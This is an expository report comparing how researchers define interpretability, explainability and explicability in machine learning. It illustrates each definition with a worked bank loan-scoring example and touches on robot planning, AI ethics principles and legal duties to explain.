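# Interpretability, explicability and causal explanation as separate goals in explaining machine-learning models

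## What can be explained about a machine-learning model?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make models and their outputs understandable to people. It overlaps almost entirely with what other researchers call interpretable machine learning. People want different things from it. A developer may want to know why a model keeps making the same mistake. A pathologist may want to check that a cancer grade was based on the tissue and not the edge of the slide. An agronomist may hope that a model that predicts crop yields has learned something true about crops. Depending on the case, they need to follow the model's computation, get a usable account of one output, or know what causes what. A method that serves one of these goals may not serve the others.

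For this report, a machine-learning model is a mathematical function that takes in numbers describing a case, called *features*, and returns a *prediction*. For example, it might use a loan applicant's income and savings to predict how well she will repay. A programmer chooses the function's general form, which contains adjustable numbers called *parameters*. During *training*, a learning algorithm sets the parameters so that the predictions fit a collection of past cases. The usual measure of success is the model's accuracy on cases that the programmer kept out of the training data.

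That procedure doesn't guarantee that a person can understand the result. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with records of Portuguese school pupils, who are graded from 0 to 20. Its linear model predicts a pupil's mathematics grade from the Portuguese grade alone. The model has two parameters, 10.46 and 0.77, and both have a plain meaning. A pupil with an average grade in Portuguese gets a prediction of 10.46 in mathematics, and each further point in Portuguese adds 0.77. A three-layer neural network cut the mean squared error on held-out pupils from 16.0 to 8.9, though the comparison slightly favours the network because it also had many more features to draw on. But the network's parameters are matrices of weights, and a high value for any one weight may raise the prediction, lower it or leave it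 unchanged, depending on all the other weights.

Bigger networks are harder to understand. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, notes that a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, more than any human could follow. Researchers call this *opacity*, and they call an opaque model a *black box*. A model can also be opaque because its workings are kept secret. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, follow the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in counting proprietary models as black boxes, though such models may be quite simple.

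### A loan example

A bank with a very small model gives a case that a reader can work through by hand. Suppose that two things determine how well a person repays a loan: her income, I, and her prudence, P, meaning how careful she is with money. In the population I and P are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0. The variance of I is 1 and the variance of P is 0.75. Savings, S, and repayment, R, come about as follows:

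S = 0.5·I + P

R = 2·I + 2·P

All four quantities are measured from their averages, so an income of −1 is one standard deviation below the mean. The 0.75 gives savings a variance of 1 as well (0.25 from income plus 0.75 from prudence), which puts income and savings on the same scale. Their correlation is 0.5, because people who earn more tend to save more.

The bank sees income and savings but cannot see prudence. It scores each applicant with the model

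f = I + 2·S

and approves the loan when f ≥ 0. This score predicts repayment without any error. The savings equation gives P = S − 0.5·I, and putting that into the equation for repayment yields

R = 2·I + 2·(S − 0.5·I) = I + 2·S = f.

No real credit model performs this well, but assuming a perfect model rules out inaccuracy as the reason an explanation of f is misleading.

One applicant has I = −1 and S = −1. Her prudence, which the bank does not measure directly, must therefore be −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. Her score is −1 − 2 = −3, and the bank refuses her.

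In the United States, the bank would have to give her an explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) studies the "adverse action notice", in which a lender must list the principal reasons for turning a consumer down. As lenders have started using black-box models for these decisions, researchers have proposed explanation algorithms to generate the notices.

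### The world, the model and the decision

A person who asks about this refusal could be asking about the world, the model or the decision. The world here means people, their earnings and habits, and how these lead to repayment, as described by the equations for S and R. "Do people who save more repay better?" is a question about the world. The model is the formula f = I + 2·S that runs on the bank's computer, and a question about it would be "Does the bank give more weight to savings than to income?" The decision is the outcome of this one application, with its score of −3, so "Why did she get −3?" is a question about the decision.

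A model can predict the world perfectly and still have a different structure from it. Savings have a coefficient of 2 in the bank's score but do not appear in the equation for repayment. The bank uses them as a stand-in for prudence, which it cannot observe. It is easy to mistake one kind of explanation for another, particularly when the model is accurate.

*Methods Overview* describes several layers between the world and an explanation. People record part of the world as data, an algorithm fits a model to the data, and an interpretation method produces output from the model for a human to read. Someone who wants to learn about the world from an explanation has to work back through all of these layers. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) states that interpretation methods primarily explain the trained model, give only a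 limited, secondary view of the training data, and reveal far less about the process that generated the data.

Freiesleben and colleagues think that many disputes over methods arise because researchers don't say what they are studying. They distinguish *model audit*, which is meant to teach us about the model, from *scientific inference*, which is meant to teach us about the phenomenon being modelled. An auditor is sceptical of the model and checks it against a legal rule or known facts. She may care how it behaves on combinations of features that never occur in real life, since these can expose a fault. A scientist has to trust the model, at least after several rounds of auditing, and has no use for behaviour that corresponds to nothing in the world.

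Freiesleben and colleagues are fairly optimistic about using models for scientific inference. A model trained to minimise squared error approximates the average outcome among cases with the same features, so a suitable analysis of the model can recover facts about those averages. For example, the bank could learn that, among people with equal incomes, those with one more unit of savings repay two units more on average. This is true of the population, but it is only an association and doesn't show whether savings cause people to repay more. Freiesleben and colleagues say that their method yields nothing stronger than associations without additional assumptions.

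The same choice arises in the technical details of explanation methods. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, examine methods that divide a prediction among its features, giving each a number. Researchers had disagreed about which of the two main ways of dividing the prediction is right in general. Chen and colleagues argue that it depends on whether the user wants the numbers to be true to the model or true to the data. They find that one way works better in their credit risk example and the other in their biological discovery example.

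### How researchers sort explanations

The literature also sorts explanations by how they are produced and how much they cover. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021), which reviews more than 50 surveys of the field, defines a *global* explanation as one that covers the whole model and its logic. A *local* explanation covers an individual output, such as why an image classifier labelled a particular picture a car. In the bank example, the formula f = I + 2·S is a global explanation, and an account of the applicant's −3 is a local one.

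Understanding is *intrinsic* when it comes from how a developer built the model, for instance by restricting the learning algorithm to short lists of if-then rules or to formulas with few terms. An explanation is *post-hoc* when it comes from analysing the model after training. Some post-hoc methods are *model-specific*, meaning they work on internal parts that only some kinds of model have, such as the neurons of a network. Others are *model-agnostic* and need only the ability to feed in inputs and read the outputs. For example, an outside auditor who cannot see the bank's formula could shuffle the savings figures among past applicants, run the altered records through the score, and measure how much worse the predictions become. This would show her how heavily the score's accuracy depends on savings.

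These distinctions are old but still in use. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, treat them as three independent axes, so a method's place on one does not determine its place on another. In practice, most methods in their field are post-hoc, model-specific and local. The labels can also be loose, since hybrid methods can carry several at once (*GFGE*, 2026). Logistic regression is a standard example of an intrinsically interpretable model, but its user has to process the coefficients after training before reading them as odds (*Methods Overview*).

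### Faithfulness

An explanation can be local, post-hoc and model-agnostic and still be wrong about the model. The usual term for accuracy here is *faithfulness*, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper contrasts this with *plausibility*, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Suppose the bank told its applicant that it had refused her because she had recently changed jobs. She might believe it, since lenders do care about employment history, but f contains no term for it, so the explanation would be plausible and unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this combination may be the worst case where the stakes are legal, as when a judge relies on an explanation of a predicted risk of reoffending.

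They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation that is simpler than the model leaves something out, so it will fail to match the model on some inputs, and critics who look for a counterexample will usually find one. Users need to know whether the explanation is faithful enough for their task and inputs. Intrinsic explanations, in their view, need checking too. Many researchers had treated attention weights, the numbers that some language models use to weigh the words of a text against each other, as a ready-made explanation until experiments cast doubt on this.

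Shanklin and colleagues use a slightly different definition: the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's *behaviour* for a particular input. The difference can matter. If one program computes the bank's score by multiplication and another looks up the same answers in a table, their behaviour is identical, but it would be strange to say that they use the same reasoning.

Even when an explanation targets a model's behaviour, tests of its faithfulness can conflict. Suppose another lender approves anyone with high income or high savings, and an explanation of its decision to approve an applicant with both cites only her income. One test keeps the income figure and blanks out the savings. The approval stands, so income was sufficient and the explanation passes. A second test blanks out the income instead. The approval still stands, so the decision did not depend on income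 and the explanation fails. Shanklin and colleagues show that common tests, including formal versions of these two, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In their view, the definition does not settle which test to use, and whoever picks one has to justify it by what the explanation is for.

### Three goals and three questions

This vocabulary allows working definitions of the three goals. *Interpretability* is the degree to which a person can follow how the model itself turns inputs into outputs. *Explicability*, which machine-learning researchers more often call *explainability*, means that a system's outputs can be explained in terms their audience can use, whatever the model looks like inside. A *causal explanation* states what would change if something else were changed, and it has to specify whether the change is in the model or in the world.

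This division is a nonstandard way of comparing usages. Marcinkevičs and Vogt find no agreement among machine-learning researchers on what interpretability is. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as the same thing, while Schwalbe and Finzel make explicability a weaker property than explainability. In *Learning from learning machines*, Pion-Tonachini, Bouchard and colleagues (2021) use "explainability" for how a model works and "interpretability" for what it lets people discover about the world, including cause and effect, which nearly swaps the labels. Causal terms can be ambiguous too. Innani and colleagues use "causal validity" to mean that altering a highlighted region of an image alters the model's prediction, which does not show what causes the disease. Because usage varies, it helps to check a paper's own definitions first.

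Each goal raises a different question about the refused applicant. Interpretability concerns whether she or the loan officer can follow the steps that led from an income of −1 and savings of −1 to a refusal. Explicability concerns what the bank should write in its notice, given that she may want to understand the refusal, contest it or do better next time. Causal explanation concerns whether saving more would make her a better borrower or only raise her score.

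## How do authors separate interpretability from explainability?

Some authors treat interpretability and explainability as the same property. Others separate them but define the difference in different ways, so two authors can give the same model opposite labels even when they agree about how it works.

### One word for both

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". This definition already includes explaining, so it leaves no room for explainability as a second property. They want tests of explanation quality that work the same way whether the explanation is the model itself or something an analyst has extracted from a black box. The bank's formula would count, and so would a good summary of a network that nobody at the bank could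 read.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's broad view of interpretability makes sense given why they think people want it. A bank may want its lending to be fair without being able to write fairness down as a formula for the computer to optimise. They call this an incompleteness in how the problem has been formalised, and they see explanations as one way to make its effects visible. An explanation is then useful to the bank if a person can use it to check for unfairness.

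Tim Miller also equates the two words in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which draws on findings from the social sciences. Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, report his definition of interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". This makes interpretability depend on the observer as well as the model. The word "cause" is ambiguous, though. When a bank refuses an applicant, it could mean a step in the bank's computation or something in the applicant's life.

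*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) uses the single term "interpretability" but distinguishes two ideas within it. One is transparency, meaning that people understand how the model works. The other is post-hoc explanation, which gives people useful information without necessarily showing how the model works. For example, a program might support its diagnosis of a tumour by showing the doctor similar tumours from past cases.

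Lipton points out that human decision-makers are interpretable only in the post-hoc sense. People often call them interpretable because they can give reasons for what they do, but nobody can follow the workings of a loan officer's brain, and the process that produces her reasons may be separate from the one that produced her decision. Lipton concludes that a claim about interpretability means little unless its author says which definition it uses.

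### Built in or added afterwards

Many authors give Lipton's two ideas separate names. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) reserves "interpretable" for models designed to be understood and uses "explaining" for what researchers do to a black box. According to the definitions that Graziani and colleagues collected, Rudin thinks interpretability depends too much on the domain for a general-purpose definition. An interpretable model is restricted in form so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the structure of the domain. An explanation is separate from the model and may misdescribe what the model computes. Rudin mainly argues against relying on such explanations in high-stakes decisions, but her vocabulary has spread beyond that argument. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still contrasts intrinsic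 interpretability with post-hoc explainability, though it describes interpretability as still ill-defined.

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) make a similar distinction in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 contributions. They call interpretability a passive characteristic, the degree to which a model makes sense to a human observer. Explainability is an active characteristic, which covers "any action or procedure taken by a model" to clarify its internal functions. On this account, the bank's formula f = I + 2·S is interpretable even if nobody explains it. Explainability involves giving the applicant details and reasons, and these have to suit their audience, so a notice that satisfies a loan officer may not help her. They accept that people can explain almost any model after training, but hold that a model's interpretability comes from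 its design.

The word "active" is slightly misleading, because a trained network takes no action when an analyst runs a separate program to study it. The survey is also inconsistent. A few lines after calling interpretability passive, it defines the term again as an ability to explain, in nearly the same words as Doshi-Velez and Kim. A reader could cite it as support for either separating or merging interpretability and explainability.

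### What a system gives its user

In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) began by searching conference proceedings from 2007 to 2016 for strings such as "explain", "interpret" and "compreh", to see how research communities use the words. These strings were much more frequent at a cognitive science conference than at conferences on machine learning, language processing and computer vision. Language researchers wrote about explanation near words like "features" and "examples", while researchers at the machine-learning conference paired it with "methods" and "algorithms". String matching is crude, since it also picks up authors who are merely explaining their own results, but Doran and colleagues use it only to motivate their definitions.

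They distinguish three kinds of system:

- An *opaque* system hides how it turns inputs into outputs.
- An *interpretable* system lets users see, study and understand the mathematics that connects inputs to outputs.
- A *comprehensible* system produces symbols alongside its output, usually words or pictures, which help users relate the output to the input.

A comprehensible system can still be opaque, and *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) calls such a system a "communicating black box". Doran and colleagues compare it to a doctor who tells a patient the main indicators in the test results but not how the tests work. The doctor resembles an interpretable model when she takes a colleague through the technical steps from symptoms to diagnosis.

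If the bank published its formula, the system would be interpretable to anyone who could follow the arithmetic. If it kept the formula secret but printed "income below average, savings below average" under the refusal, the system would be comprehensible but opaque. The applicant would have to work out for herself how these figures led to the refusal, and she might wrongly conclude that they counted equally. Doran and colleagues worry about this because people with different background knowledge can build different explanations from the same symbols. They therefore call a system "truly explainable" only if it also does the reasoning, for instance by combining its symbols with stored knowledge about the domain, and delivers a finished explanation.

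*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) rejects the distinction between interpretable and comprehensible systems as unnecessary in practice. It argues that hidden workings limit how accurately an explanation can describe a model, so a measure of the explanation's fidelity already captures the difference. This argument depends on what fidelity measures. For example, an explanation of a bank's model could reproduce every decision, and so score perfectly on a test that compares outputs, without showing how the model reaches those decisions.

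### Interpretability as only half of the job

In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) treat explainability as more demanding than interpretability. They judge an explanation by its *interpretability*, or whether it describes the system's internals simply enough for a person to understand, and its *completeness*, or whether it describes the system's operation accurately. An explanation is more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations.

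These aims usually conflict. ResNet, a widely used image classifier, has about 50 million parameters and carries out about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture. A list of all of them would be a complete explanation but useless to a human reader. The bank example shows the same conflict on a small scale. "We refuse people with below-average savings" is easy to understand and fits our applicant, but someone with an income of 1 and savings of −0.4 scores 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the bank approves him. The formula gets both cases right, and with only two terms it is also easy to understand. An explanation of ResNet has to give up some completeness or some ease of understanding.

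Gilpin and colleagues argue that interpretability alone isn't enough for people to trust a black box. An explainable system must also be complete, and people must be able to audit it and get relevant answers from it. They write, "Explainable models are interpretable by default, but the reverse is not always true." This is nearly the opposite of Rudin's ranking, since they treat explainability as a further standard that an interpretable model may not meet, while Rudin thinks a model that needs explaining is usually not interpretable.

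The two terms can also be separated by what they apply to, rather than by which property is more demanding. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) reports a proposal by Montavon and colleagues in which interpretability concerns an abstract concept, such as a class that the model predicts, and explainability concerns one decision. With an image classifier, an interpretation might be a picture of what the model treats as a typical car. An explanation would pick out the parts of a particular photograph that led the model to label it a car. Both could come from analysing the same black box after training, so this distinction does not correspond to Rudin's.

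### Who equates the terms and who separates them

Graziani and colleagues tabulated the definitions in the machine-learning literature. They name six papers that equate "interpretable" with "explainable", including Miller's, and eight that clearly distinguish them, including those by Rudin, Lipton and Barredo Arrieta. They take this to suggest that separating the terms is more popular, but eight against six is weak evidence, especially from a table that they say is not exhaustive. They also list Lipton in one passage with those who use the words interchangeably and in another with those who distinguish them. His paper can be read either way because he uses one word for two ideas.

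Their own proposal came out of a round table in April 2021, to which they invited 18 experts from eight fields, including law, sociology and healthcare. The definition borrows from mathematical logic, where interpreting a theory means translating it into another theory so that every theorem stays valid. Similarly, an AI system is interpretable if people can translate its working principles and outcomes into human-understandable language without affecting the system's validity. For example, "The bank adds your income to twice your savings" is such a translation. They include post-hoc methods as a way to achieve interpretability, and use "explainability" to name the research field that produces explanations for complex systems.

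Post-hoc methods often only approximate the model, so Graziani and colleagues relax the definition to admit approximations that preserve validity as far as possible. The relaxed definition is usable, but it lacks the strictness implied by the comparison with logic, and someone still has to decide how much loss of validity is acceptable.

They also found that professions use the words differently. In their comparison, EU law treats interpretability as supplying meaningful information about a system's logic and expected consequences, while sociologists connect it with trust between people and machines. They use a car to illustrate the related word "transparent": an engineer thinks of the pistons and how they fit into the engine, and a legislator thinks of what the driver needs to know to start, stop and steer.

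In *GFGE*, the computer scientist Jinfeng Zhong sorts the literature into three groups by how authors think interpretability and explainability depend on each other. The first, which includes Lipton, Montavon and Rudin, treats interpretability as a prerequisite for explainability. The second, represented by Gilpin and colleagues, takes the reverse position. The third, which includes Miller and Barredo Arrieta, uses the words as synonyms.

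Zhong's classification is useful as a rough guide, but several of its placements are doubtful. If interpretability is a prerequisite for explainability, then every explainable model must be interpretable, which is what Gilpin and colleagues say. But Zhong also describes the prerequisite group as believing that a transparent model can explain its outputs by default, which would make interpretability *sufficient* for explainability, not just *necessary*. Gilpin and colleagues accept that it is necessary but deny that it is sufficient. Rudin also fits poorly in the prerequisite group, because on her usage researchers routinely explain uninterpretable models. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, whom Zhong lists as treating the two terms as synonyms, explicitly criticise their "interchangeable misuse".

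### Making sense of evidence and giving an account

Zhong proposes using "interpretability" and "explainability" for different things that people do rather than for different kinds of model. The proposal draws on a distinction from knowledge management between *sense-reading*, which is making sense of information one receives, and *sense-giving*, which is conveying meaning to someone else. Interpretability is then the degree to which an observer can get a meaningful understanding from something, such as a model, a dataset or another person's account. Explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate an account meant to make an outcome understandable.

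On this view an explanation passes through several hands. At the bank it would go roughly as follows:

1. An analyst reads the evidence. She needs to know what the data mean, for instance what an income of −1 stands for. She also needs to understand the formula, or to run a post-hoc analysis if she can't.
2. She selects what matters for the question and writes the notice. This is the sense-giving step, so it is where explainability comes in.
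3. The applicant reads the notice and tries to make sense of it, using her own background knowledge.

Zhong defines interpretability separately for data, models and explanations, and one can be high while another is low. The bank's formula is easy to follow, but a notice containing only "score −3, threshold 0" would not help most applicants understand the decision. Conversely, an applicant can easily understand a notice whose writer misread the model.

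Zhong's scheme covers much of what the other definitions describe. Rudin focuses on what the analyst can read directly in the model, and Miller on whether an observer ends up understanding. The scheme also does not assume that communication succeeds, since Zhong treats the recipient's understanding as something researchers have to test. However, the proposal is purely conceptual. Zhong mapped existing methods onto the scheme without independent coders or user studies, so there is no evidence yet that other researchers would apply it in the same way or that it leads to better explanations.

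### Structure and domain knowledge

In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) say that interpretability is about a model's structure and explainability is about its scientific content. They call a model interpretable to the extent that people can understand or approximate its inner workings, and explainable to the extent that people can map this understanding onto existing knowledge of the subject.

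Newton's law of gravity shows what they mean by structure. The law would be just as interpretable if the gravitational constant had a different value, because the formula would be equally easy to follow. Whether the value is right, and what it implies about gravity, are questions about content. The distinction also applies to models without machine learning. Astrophysicists use simple formulas fitted to simulations to describe the density of dark matter in a halo, the cloud that surrounds a galaxy. They know how each parameter changes the density curve but can't say why the curve has that shape, so the formulas are interpretable but not fully explainable.

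Anyone can follow the bank's score, f = I + 2·S, but the formula doesn't show why savings count for twice as much as income. The equations for savings and repayment explain both weights. Savings get a weight of 2 because they stand in for prudence, and each unit of prudence adds 2 to repayment. Each unit of income also adds 2 to repayment, but it raises savings by 0.5, which already adds 1 to the score, so income gets a weight of only 1. The formula is interpretable without these equations, but it is explainable in the physicists' sense only to someone who knows them.

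Gambhir and colleagues go through the four possible combinations:

- **Interpretable and explainable.** Newtonian gravity and the other classical theories of physics belong here. So may simple machine-learning models, such as shallow decision trees, if their parameters mean something in the domain.
- **Interpretable but not explainable.** This is fairly common. A researcher may be able to see which visual patterns activate part of an image network and have no idea how they relate to anything physical.
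- **Neither.** Their main example is a proprietary language model whose workings are closed to its users. They think such models can assist scientists but have a questionable role as scientific models.
- **Explainable but not interpretable.** In general, they say, such models "do not exist". Before anyone can connect part of a model to domain knowledge, they must have identified that part and understood something about it.

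They test the last claim on two hard cases. One is an extremely long calculation in the theory of the strong nuclear force, whose integrals are almost impossible to work through. Physicists can still see how the result depends on the strength of the force, and this partial interpretation lets them explain it. The other is a *surrogate*, here a machine-learning model that imitates a slow simulation. Its inner workings may be opaque, but researchers can test how it responds under different conditions and compare its responses with the physics it is supposed to reproduce.

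Both cases show that the claim is about models with no interpretability at all. Gambhir and colleagues say that surrogates need little interpretability and a great deal of explainability, so a model can have low interpretability and high explainability. Their quadrants are regions on two continuous scales, and some models are hard to place. They put AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, under "neither", yet in a footnote they attribute part of its success to the evolutionary knowledge built into its design.

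The table sets the definitions side by side.

| Source | Interpretability | Explainability | What the terms apply to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Ability to explain or present in understandable terms to a human | No separate definition | A machine-learning system, whether the explanation is the model itself or post-hoc |
| Lipton | Umbrella term for transparency and post-hoc explanation | No separate property; explanations form the post-hoc part | Transparency: the mechanism. Post-hoc explanation: information drawn from the model |
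| *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* | Degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision | Same as interpretability | An observer's understanding of a decision |
| Doran and colleagues | Users can see, study and understand the mathematical mapping | "Truly explainable" systems do the reasoning and deliver a finished explanation | A system in relation to its user |
| Gilpin and colleagues | A description of the internals that is simple enough to understand | Interpretability together with completeness | Interpretability: a description. Explainability: a system that can account for its behaviour |
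| Rudin | A restricted form that is useful to someone or respects the domain's structure | A post-hoc account of a black box | Interpretability: the model. Explanation: a separate object |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Passive: how far a model makes sense to an observer | Active: details and reasons that make its functioning clear to an audience | Interpretability: the model's design. Explainability: an act of clarifying |
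| Graziani and colleagues | Possibility of translation into human language that preserves validity | The research field that generates explanations | Interpretability: an AI system. Explainability: a branch of research |
| *GFGE* | Degree to which an observer can get a meaningful understanding | Capacity to construct and communicate an account | Interpretability: reading data, models or accounts. Explainability: addressing a recipient |
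| Gambhir and colleagues | Ability to understand or approximate the inner workings | Ability to map that understanding onto domain knowledge | Interpretability: structure. Explainability: scientific content |

### One network, two verdicts

Rudin's usage and the physicists' seem to contradict each other. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a neural network that has thousands of weights but returns the same score as the formula for every pair of income and savings figures. Nobody can follow the network's calculations, so an analyst runs an *attribution* method, which divides the score among the features. The method compares the refused applicant, who scored −3, with an applicant with average income and savings, who would score 0. It assigns −1 to income and −2 to savings.

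In Rudin's usage, the network is not interpretable, because its developers didn't give it a form that people can understand. The attribution is an explanation of a black box, so the network is explainable but not interpretable. The physicists say this combination does not exist in general.

The physicists would describe the same network differently. They class attribution as a post-hoc *interpretability* tool because it shows roughly how the output depends on the inputs. The numbers −1 and −2 therefore make the network somewhat interpretable, but not yet explainable, because nobody has related them to what is known about borrowers. A credit analyst could do that by, for example, recognising the large share for savings as a sign of how careful people are with money. Until then, the physicists would put the network in the opposite quadrant, even though both sides agree on every fact about it.

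Rudin's and the physicists' claims do not contradict each other when the case is described without the words "interpretability" and "explainability". The developers did not design the network to be understandable, an analyst described its behaviour after training, and nobody has connected that description with domain knowledge. Rudin's usage implies that a model can have a post-hoc description without an understandable design. The physicists claim that connecting a model with domain knowledge first requires some description of the model, whether from its design or from later analysis.

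The physicists' claim is also largely a matter of definition. They define explainability as mapping "our interpretation of a model" onto existing knowledge, so a model without an interpretation can't be explainable. They also conjecture that any model with apparent scientific or predictive value must have something explainable or partly interpretable about it. This is a more substantive claim about the world, but "something" is so weak a requirement that a counterexample would be hard to find.

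Researchers still disagree about how much a post-hoc description is worth. Rudin thinks such descriptions can be unreliable and misleading. If so, the credit analyst may be finding a sensible reason for numbers that misrepresent the network. The numbers are right in this example because the score is a simple sum, but if the effect of savings depended on income, one number per feature could not show it. Gambhir and colleagues are more willing to work with approximations, though they warn users to decide in advance how they will use attribution scores, so that they don't read their own expectations into them. Agreeing on vocabulary won't settle which attitude is right, because that depends on how faithful particular methods are to particular models.

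The two sides also consider different uses. Gambhir and colleagues tolerate an opaque surrogate when it accurately reproduces a simulation that physicists already understand, and when researchers have checked where it fails. Rudin writes about decisions in areas such as criminal justice and healthcare. A lender's situation is closer to the cases she discusses, because it has no trusted simulation of its borrowers to check the network against.

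## What does "explicability" mean?

"Explicability" has at least three meanings in work on artificial intelligence. Some authors use it to mean explainability. Researchers in robot planning use it for behaviour that matches what an observer expects. In ethics and policy, it is the principle that people should be able to understand an AI system and hold someone responsible for it. A system can be explicable in one sense but not in the others.

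### Another word for explainability

The French and Spanish words for explainability are *explicabilité* and *explicabilidad*, which authors who usually write in those languages sometimes translate as "explicability". These authors tend to mean what other machine-learning researchers call explainability, usually the post-hoc kind.

Other authors use the word as an umbrella term. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, collects demands for "transparency", "explainability" and "understandability" from companies, campaign groups and academics, and treats them all as demands for explicability. He makes an exception for some uses of "transparency", since a company can be open about its training data without being able to explain a single decision. Adams (2023), in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, describes a scheme by Ursin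 and colleagues with four levels of explicability: disclosure, intelligibility, interpretability and explainability. Interpretability is therefore one part of explicability in this scheme.

### Behaviour that people expect

In robotics the word has a narrower, mathematical meaning. A robot's *plan* is the sequence of actions that takes it from its present situation to its goal, and an ordinary planning program looks for the cheapest plan, measured for example in time or energy. Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, add a penalty for surprising the people who are watching. The robot chooses the plan π that minimises

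cost(π) + α · distance(π, E)

where E is the plan that the observer expects and α is the weight given to her expectations. If α is 0, the robot ignores the observer and takes the cheapest plan.

Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver medicine to a ward, and the staff expect it to use the main corridor. The robot has detected a wet floor there and would have to slow down, so the main corridor would take 12 minutes and a back route 10. The main corridor is the expected plan, so its distance from E is 0, and we can suppose the back route's distance is 4. With α = 0.25, the back route scores 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 11, so the robot chooses it over the main corridor, which scores 12. With α = 1, the back route scores 14, so the robot takes the main corridor, which is two minutes slower but won't puzzle the staff.

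Zhang and colleagues assume that people make sense of a robot's actions by matching them to tasks, such as "fetching the medicine". Since a robot usually can't look up what people expect of it, the researchers collect examples in which people label actions with tasks, and train a model to predict the labels. They then use the model to estimate how explicable a new plan would be.

Explicability in this sense is a property of behaviour relative to an observer. A nurse who also knew about the wet floor would expect the back route, so the same journey would be explicable to her and baffling to her colleague. Telling the staff about the wet floor would also make the back route explicable, because it would change what they expect without changing the plan. Explicability doesn't depend on whether people can understand the program itself. An opaque neural network might drive the robot exactly as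 everyone expects, while a program that anyone could read might send it on a route that makes no sense to the staff.

In a survey of this research, Chakraborti and colleagues (2019) distinguish explicable behaviour from *legible* behaviour, which reveals the robot's goal, and *predictable* behaviour, which lets an observer guess what the robot will do next.

This meaning doesn't transfer well to lending. A refusal would count as explicable if the applicant expected it, even if she never learned the reason. The bank could also become more explicable by changing its decisions to match applicants' expectations, without explaining anything to them.

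### An ethical principle

The ethical meaning comes mainly from *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), the report of a European initiative on the ethics of AI. It compared six existing sets of principles, 47 principles in all, including sets from a House of Lords committee and the engineering body IEEE. Much of this material fitted the four principles commonly used in medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. But all six documents also included, in varying terms, the need for people to understand how AI systems make decisions and to hold them to account. The four principles did not cover this, so Floridi and colleagues added a fifth, explicability.

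They define explicability as a combination of *intelligibility*, which answers "how does it work?", and *accountability*, which answers "who is responsible for the way it works?" It makes the other four principles workable. People can't tell whether a system does good or harm unless they understand what it is doing. They can't make an informed choice about handing a decision over to AI unless they know how it would act in their place. Justice requires that someone answer for a bad outcome, which requires some understanding of how it came about.

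The bank's formula, f = I + 2·S, makes its decision largely intelligible, because the refused applicant can check how she got −3 when she needed at least 0. But she can't learn from the formula who chose the threshold, who checks that her figures are right or who can reverse the decision. Suppose a clerk had entered her savings wrongly and the true figure was 0.5. The correct score would be −1 + 1 = 0, and the bank should have approved her. She could show this with simple arithmetic, but that wouldn't help her if nobody at the bank had a duty to look at it.

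To fill this gap, Floridi and colleagues recommend that people be able to get a "factual, direct, and clear explanation" of socially significant decisions, and that courts be able to scrutinise the algorithms behind them. A court might order a company to disclose commercially sensitive information. Where disclosure would be too dangerous, the company might use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. They also propose an ombudsperson for AI, a guided complaints process and compulsory liability insurance for some kinds of system.

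Most of these measures could also apply to a black box. A bank that uses an unreadable neural network could let a senior officer overturn the network's refusals and could compensate people for mistakes. The bank would then have much of the accountability, even though the network would remain hard to understand. But accountability partly depends on intelligibility, because an officer who doesn't know why the network rejected an application will find it hard to judge whether the rejection was a mistake.

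The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI made explicability one of the principles in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). The group accepts that nobody may be able to explain why a black-box model produced a particular output. In such cases it asks for other measures, such as records that let an auditor trace what the system did. The degree of explicability required depends on how serious the consequences of an error would be. A system can therefore satisfy the principle to some extent without being interpretable.

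### Legal duties to explain

Some of what the principle requires is already law. In the United States, an adverse action notice must give specific reasons, and stating that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score isn't enough. A notice that gave only "score −3, threshold 0" would break the rules, while "savings too low" would at least be specific.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer makes a decision about them without human involvement and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision reached only in a recital, which is part of its non-binding preamble.

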